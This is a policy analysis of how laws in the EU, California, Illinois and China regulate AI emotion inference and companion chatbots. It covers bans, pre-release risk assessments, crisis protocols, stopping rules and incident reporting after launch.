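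Each stage needs a stopping rule, set before the stage begins so that nobody can explain away a bad result. The university's rule might be to withdraw the model if it misses two of the first 50 urgent messages, which would take about two months to arrive.

| True miss rate | Chance that the rule stops the model |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | 9% |
| 2% | 26% |
| 5% | 72% |
| 10% | 97% |

The rule almost always stops a very bad version and seldom stops a good one, but it lets a model with a 5% miss rate continue more than a quarter of the time. A stricter rule, such as stopping at the first miss, would stop more bad versions but would also stop a model with a 1% miss rate about 40% of the time.

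Retesting requires the university to store some of the most private messages that students ever write, and a leak would be disastrous. The stored messages also become less useful with age, and if the university keeps adjusting its instructions until the model does well on them, a good score will no longer predict how the model handles new messages. Restoring an earlier version works only while the provider still offers it. After that, the counsellors would have to return to reading messages in order of arrival. A stopping rule takes effect only after the model has put two students in urgent need in the wrong queue, and the service will know about them only if a counsellor reads the routine messages carefully enough to notice.

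## What does the law require, and who watches after launch?

A university can choose whether to test a message-sorting model and set itself a stopping rule. Legislators who want to make precautions compulsory can ban a use, require evidence before release, or impose duties on a company while people are using its product.

A ban is relatively easy to enforce. An inspector only has to show that an employer used the software, not that it misread anyone, which matters when employees never complain because they don't know a score exists. But a ban stops uses that would have helped people. Requiring evidence before a product is used keeps those uses possible, and makes the company that profits from the product pay to find out whether it is safe. The tests may still miss slow harms, and a small company may not be able to afford them. Duties that apply during use can catch what the tests missed,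 though often only after someone has been hurt.

In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*, would have barred companies from offering AI chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations. No company can guarantee that about a language model, so the bill might have been a ban in practice. In September 2026, he signed a law that instead requires companies to assess the risks.

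### Would perfect accuracy make a ban unnecessary?

The European Union's AI Act bans some emotion inference at work and in education. One reason given in *Recital 44* of its preamble is that such systems are unreliable and hard to generalise, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. If accuracy were the only concern, legislators should lift the ban once the software improved.

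The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* also cite the imbalance of power between employers and workers, and the rights to privacy, dignity and freedom of thought. More accurate software doesn't weaken these reasons, and it would take away more of a worker's privacy.

Opponents of a permanent ban can reply that employers already hold sensitive information, such as sick notes, under rules that limit its use, but an employee usually hands over a sick note herself. They can also say that managers guess at their staff's moods every day, and less consistently than software does, but a manager's guess doesn't create a searchable record of every message an employee sends. Asking for her consent doesn't fully answer the objection either, because she may be afraid to refuse.

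The case for a ban is strongest when the person can't refuse, someone else benefits from the reading, and an anonymous survey would serve the same purpose, and weakest when the person has asked for help. For example, the Commission would allow software that assists autistic employees, and suggests it could help people understand their colleagues' emotions.

Legislators can also ban something temporarily while researchers study it. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes SB 867, a four-year ban on making and selling toys with chatbots for children under 16. An expiry date makes much more sense when the worry is missing evidence than when it is an employer's power over its staff, which won't have changed in four years.

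### Europe's ban leaves out written words

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned selling or using AI "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

The clause containing this ban doesn't mention biometric data (data about a person's body or physical behaviour, such as their face, voice or gait). But the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that uses biometric data, and the Commission applies the same condition to the ban for consistency. On its reading, the ban covers software that infers emotion from the way someone types, but not from the content of written text, such as an insurance claims handler's messages to a colleague.

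The Commission's guidelines give a harmless example of permitted text analysis, a program that identifies the style or tone of an article. But they exclude from the ban every system that infers emotions without biometric data, which would include one that scores staff messages for emotion. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the guidelines aren't binding. A court could read the ban literally and apply it to text, though Recital 44 refers to biometric data, which supports the Commission's reading.

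This is a poor place to draw the line. The reasons in the recital also apply to text, since models misread dialect and understatement, and an employer has the same power over an employee whether she types or speaks. A call centre might try to avoid the ban by transcribing its agents' calls and scoring only the transcripts.

For biometric systems, the ban protects contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. A call centre may analyse its customers' voices for anger. It may analyse its agents' voices only for training, and only if the results can't affect anyone's assessment or promotion. The medical and safety exceptions are narrow, because therapeutic use requires a certified medical device and safety covers protecting life and health but not preventing theft. Software that looks for burnout or depression among staff or students remains illegal, even if it is meant to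 help them.

Under the EU AI Act, fatigue doesn't count as an emotion, so a system may warn a tired lorry driver. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* objects that fatigue and pain can look like emotions, and that the rules are unclear about whether detecting a mood counts as emotion recognition.

### What applies in Europe, and when

Outside work and education, the AI Act permits most emotion recognition but classifies it as high-risk. Providers will have to meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The Omnibus didn't delay the duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is analysing them. That duty and the duty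 to disclose that a chatbot is an AI have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site.

The notice duty uses the same biometric definition, so it doesn't cover a worker whose employer scores only her words. The high-risk rules may still protect her, because they also cover software used to recruit workers or evaluate their performance or behaviour. From December 2027, an insurance company that used an "engagement" score to decide promotions would probably have to tell its staff about the software and have a competent person oversee it.

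Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes draft guidance under which the provider of a multi-purpose system, such as a general-purpose chatbot, can avoid the high-risk duties by consistently excluding high-risk uses from its documentation, marketing and contracts. If a manager then uses the chatbot to rank staff by how resentful they seem anyway, the employer can count as the provider under the AI Act. The employer then bears the burden of proof, though it may know very little about how the model works.

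Platform workers, such as delivery riders who get their jobs through an app, will have better protection. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision systems to process any personal data on these workers' emotional or psychological state. The ban isn't limited to biometric data, and the directive also protects workers' private conversations. Riders' messages will therefore have protection that the AI Act, on the Commission's reading, doesn't give to office workers' messages. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024).

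### California's AB 1883

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. It bans employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict anyone's emotional state, or to collect data from their nervous systems. California laws generally take effect on the following 1 January unless they specify another date, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

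Published accounts disagree about what the law covers, but the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) resolves most of the disagreement. It defines a surveillance tool to include any system that collects employees' communications, so the ban extends beyond biometric data. California would therefore bar the insurance company from scoring the claims handler's messages.

Whether employees can sue is slightly less clear. Amendments in a Senate committee removed that right, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, although a National Law Review article published before the signing had reported that employees could sue. The law now gives enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, but one sentence still says that an employee may recover a penalty. A later National Law Review article says that employees have no direct right to sue but may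 be able to claim penalties on the state's behalf under a separate law, the Private Attorneys General Act.

Some accounts leave out the safety exception, which allows an employer to use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety" but doesn't define the phrase. A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier version that allowed safety tools only if their AI didn't infer emotional states. Because the legislature dropped that condition, the final law probably allows some emotion inference for safety. The National Law Review's earlier article suggests that this could include detecting burnout among clinicians, which the EU forbids if the system uses biometric data.

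| What the employer's AI does | EU AI Act ban | EU platform-work directive | AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers anger from a worker's voice | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Infers anger from the rhythm of typing | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Infers anger from written messages | Allowed, on the Commission's reading | Banned | Banned |
| Looks for signs of burnout | Banned if it uses biometric data | Banned | Possibly allowed for safety |

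AB 1883 protects employees, so, unlike the EU's ban, it doesn't seem to cover job applicants. It also exempts some aerospace and defence work. It is less clear whether AB 1883 applies to a manager who pastes one transcript into an ordinary chatbot, because a court would have to decide whether the chatbot "collects" employee data.

The maximum penalty is $500 per violation, and the law doesn't say what counts as one violation. For a call centre with 200 agents, one violation per agent would cost up to $100,000. If every two-week pay period counted separately, a year of monitoring could cost $2.6 million.

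From July 2027, a companion measure, SB 947, bars employers from disciplining or dismissing someone solely because of an automated system's output, and requires a person to independently corroborate that output. This could help an employee facing dismissal over a false reading, but the rule doesn't cover the loss of a promotion.

### Assessing risks before release

California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, requires chatbot companies to assess risks before release. It is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI. OpenAI publicly supported the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Industry groups such as TechNet argue that lawmakers should strengthen parental controls by enforcing existing laws rather than passing new ones.

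According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), from 1 July 2027 a company must carry out and document a comprehensive assessment of the risks to children before it offers a new or substantially modified companion chatbot in California. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* adds that the company must document reasonable measures to reduce those risks. Companies that operate companion chatbots must determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children.

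This demands much less than a safety case that states in advance which results would stop a launch. The company assesses its own product, and the main requirements include no pass mark, such as a maximum share of suicidal messages that a chatbot may miss. An independent auditor must check compliance, but the first audit of a chatbot already on the market isn't due until January 2029, a year and a half after the assessments begin. Families can sue if a child suffers actual harm from a breach of certain duties, including the crisis protocol. The risk assessment isn't one of these duties, so only public prosecutors can act if a company skips it.

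Medical-device law requires more, but only of some products. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness. The maker usually has to provide evidence of safety and effectiveness before selling it. The FDA had not authorised any mental-health devices based on generative AI when its advisers discussed them in November 2025. If two chatbots held nearly identical conversations with a depressed man, but one was sold as a treatment for depression and the other as a wellness app, only the first would clearly need authorisation.

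Illinois closed part of this gap in August 2025 with a law that lets only licensed professionals provide therapy. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but can't let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make treatment decisions on its own, or detect emotions or mental states. The state can fine violators up to $10,000. The law protects people from chatbots that pose as therapists, but it also blocks good therapy chatbots and does little for people who confide in general-purpose ones.

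### Duties while people are using a chatbot

California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, imposed duties on companies whose companion chatbots are already in use. According to a California Legislature analysis, a company can't offer such a chatbot unless it has a published protocol for preventing suicidal or self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Castanet's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI* reports that companies must also remind users that they are talking to a machine, every three hours for minors. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that injured people can sue.

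SB 1119 replaces SB 243's rules for children with longer ones, most of which apply from July 2027. By default, a child may use a chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot can't remember earlier conversations, with some exceptions for those aged 16 or over. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging emotional reliance, claiming to have feelings, discouraging breaks or flattering a child excessively. These measures are unusual because they regulate a warm, validating manner that can harm a child even when the model reads their feelings correctly. But "excessive" flattery will be hard to prove from a single message, and companies and parents may disagree about when comfort becomes reliance.

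China's approach requires more emotion inference. The December 2025 draft of its measures on human-like AI services told providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, a person had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft treated dependence as a harm in itself. It also required companies to build a continuing record of users' emotional weak points, which a company or government could use for other purposes.

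### When one rule demands detection and another forbids it

| Rule | What the provider must detect | What it must do or avoid | What it must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act ban | Nothing | Avoid inferring workers' or students' emotions from biometric data | That a medical or safety use is strictly necessary |
| AB 1883 | Nothing | Avoid inferring employees' emotions with AI | Nothing in advance |
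| SB 243 | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service | Nothing before release |
| SB 1119 | Children, and imminent threats of suicide or self-harm | Follow a crisis protocol and restrict some behaviour | That it has assessed the risks, and later passed through audits |
| Illinois therapy law | Nothing; AI can't detect emotions in therapy | Leave therapy to licensed professionals | That a professional provides the therapy |
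| China's draft measures | Extreme emotions and dependence | Intervene, and bring in a person in a suicidal crisis | That large services have assessed their security |
| US device rules | Serious harm from the device | Report deaths and serious injuries | Usually, safety and effectiveness before sale |

These rules mostly govern different products, so a company can usually obey all the ones that apply to it. Difficulties arise when a service expands into something that a different rule covers. In the EU, a university could use a model to find urgent messages sent through its counselling service's online form, because the model reads only text. If the university also analysed students' voices on its phone line, it would need one of the exceptions. It could argue that detecting an immediate suicide risk protects life, but the Commission says that detecting depression in general would remain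 illegal.

An employer in California might have a similar problem with a wellbeing chatbot for staff. If an employee writes that she wants to die, the chatbot has to recognise her distress to respond well. Recognising it is probably lawful because it protects her safety. A monthly chart of staff stress would be much harder to defend on that ground, even though the same model could produce it.

Illinois law creates a more direct conflict. A clinic might want software to move suicidal messages to the top of a therapist's inbox. A lawyer could call that administrative help, but the software would have to infer something about the sender's mental state, which the law prohibits AI from doing in therapy.

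Detecting emotions can also reveal people's feelings to those around them. CBS News says that SB 1119 requires companies to notify parents if young users show signs of emotional distress. The National Law Review describes a much higher threshold, a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm. Most unhappy children aren't in immediate danger, and some are unhappy because of a parent. A company that followed the lower threshold would send many more false alarms and might lead children to stop confiding.

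SB 1119's rule that memory be off by default protects a child's privacy and may make the chatbot less absorbing. But without memory, the chatbot will miss a danger that is visible only across several conversations.

Lawmakers could reduce these conflicts by requiring companies to detect specified dangers rather than emotions in general, and by restricting how they use and keep the results. Some rules already restrict use. The Commission says that employers who use an exception can't reuse the data for any other purpose, and SB 1119 lets companies use a child's information for safety but not for targeted advertising. Lawmakers could also require companies to delete a risk flag after a short period unless it led to action. Companies would then be less able to notice a slow decline, but they wouldn't keep a record of a child's bad week for years.

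### Watching for harm after launch

Regulators should learn of serious incidents through monitoring after launch. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report these incidents, generally within 15 days. It separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. In the United States, device makers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their product may have contributed to. These rules suit sudden events, but a company would rarely have to report that a user had gradually dropped her friends for a chatbot.

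SB 1119 relies more on complaints. Companies must let third parties report incidents to them, and the state's attorney general must set up a public reporting system by January 2028. Complaints can reveal a failure that nobody tested for, but they can't show how common it is, and people rarely complain about a change in themselves that they haven't noticed. Ifländer and colleagues distinguish research on engagement, which studies a system's effect on behaviour, from research on affective safety, which studies its effect on the person. A two-hour limit controls behaviour, so a company could enforce it perfectly and still not know whether children were losing the ability to calm themselves.

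None of these rules clearly requires a company to find out what happened to people after a crisis referral. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report each year how many referrals they made. A rising number could mean more users in danger, a more sensitive detector or more false alarms. A company could learn more by asking a random sample of users who had agreed to follow-up, a week after their referral, whether they had spoken to anyone and whether it helped. With 400 replies, the estimated share who had spoken to someone would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The estimate could still be misleading if the users in most trouble didn't reply.

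Outsiders also need data to check a company's account. SB 1119's auditors must certify their results under penalty of perjury, but they examine whether a company has followed policies that comply with the law rather than measure the effect on children. The attorney general can obtain the full audit report for cause and must keep it confidential. The public gets a high-level summary, which companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't have to supply until 2032. Companies must also keep relevant conversations for at least three years if they know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of them. These records would help investigators reconstruct a death, but would not help researchers compare harmed users with similar unharmed users.

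Regulators have some power to stop a product. EU authorities can order a company to withdraw a dangerous system, and California's attorney general can ask a court for an injunction under SB 1119. The Labor Commissioner can order temporary relief under AB 1883. But none of these laws sets an automatic limit, such as a number of missed crises after which a chatbot must go offline. Any such limit should come with a plan for existing users, because people grieve when a companion service closes. A company could give notice, let users save their conversations, and help those at risk find a person to talk to.

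These laws have barely been tested through enforcement. AB 1883 has not taken effect, and most of SB 1119's duties won't apply for months. The main official actions so far rely on older powers. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into several AI companies over the risks to children who use chatbots as companions, and in October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over its safety claims. Families have also sued over deaths. All of these actions concern what chatbots said to their users. An office worker whose employer secretly scores her messages would have to discover the score before she could challenge it, and the EU's requirement to tell people about emotion recognition doesn't apply to software that reads only text.
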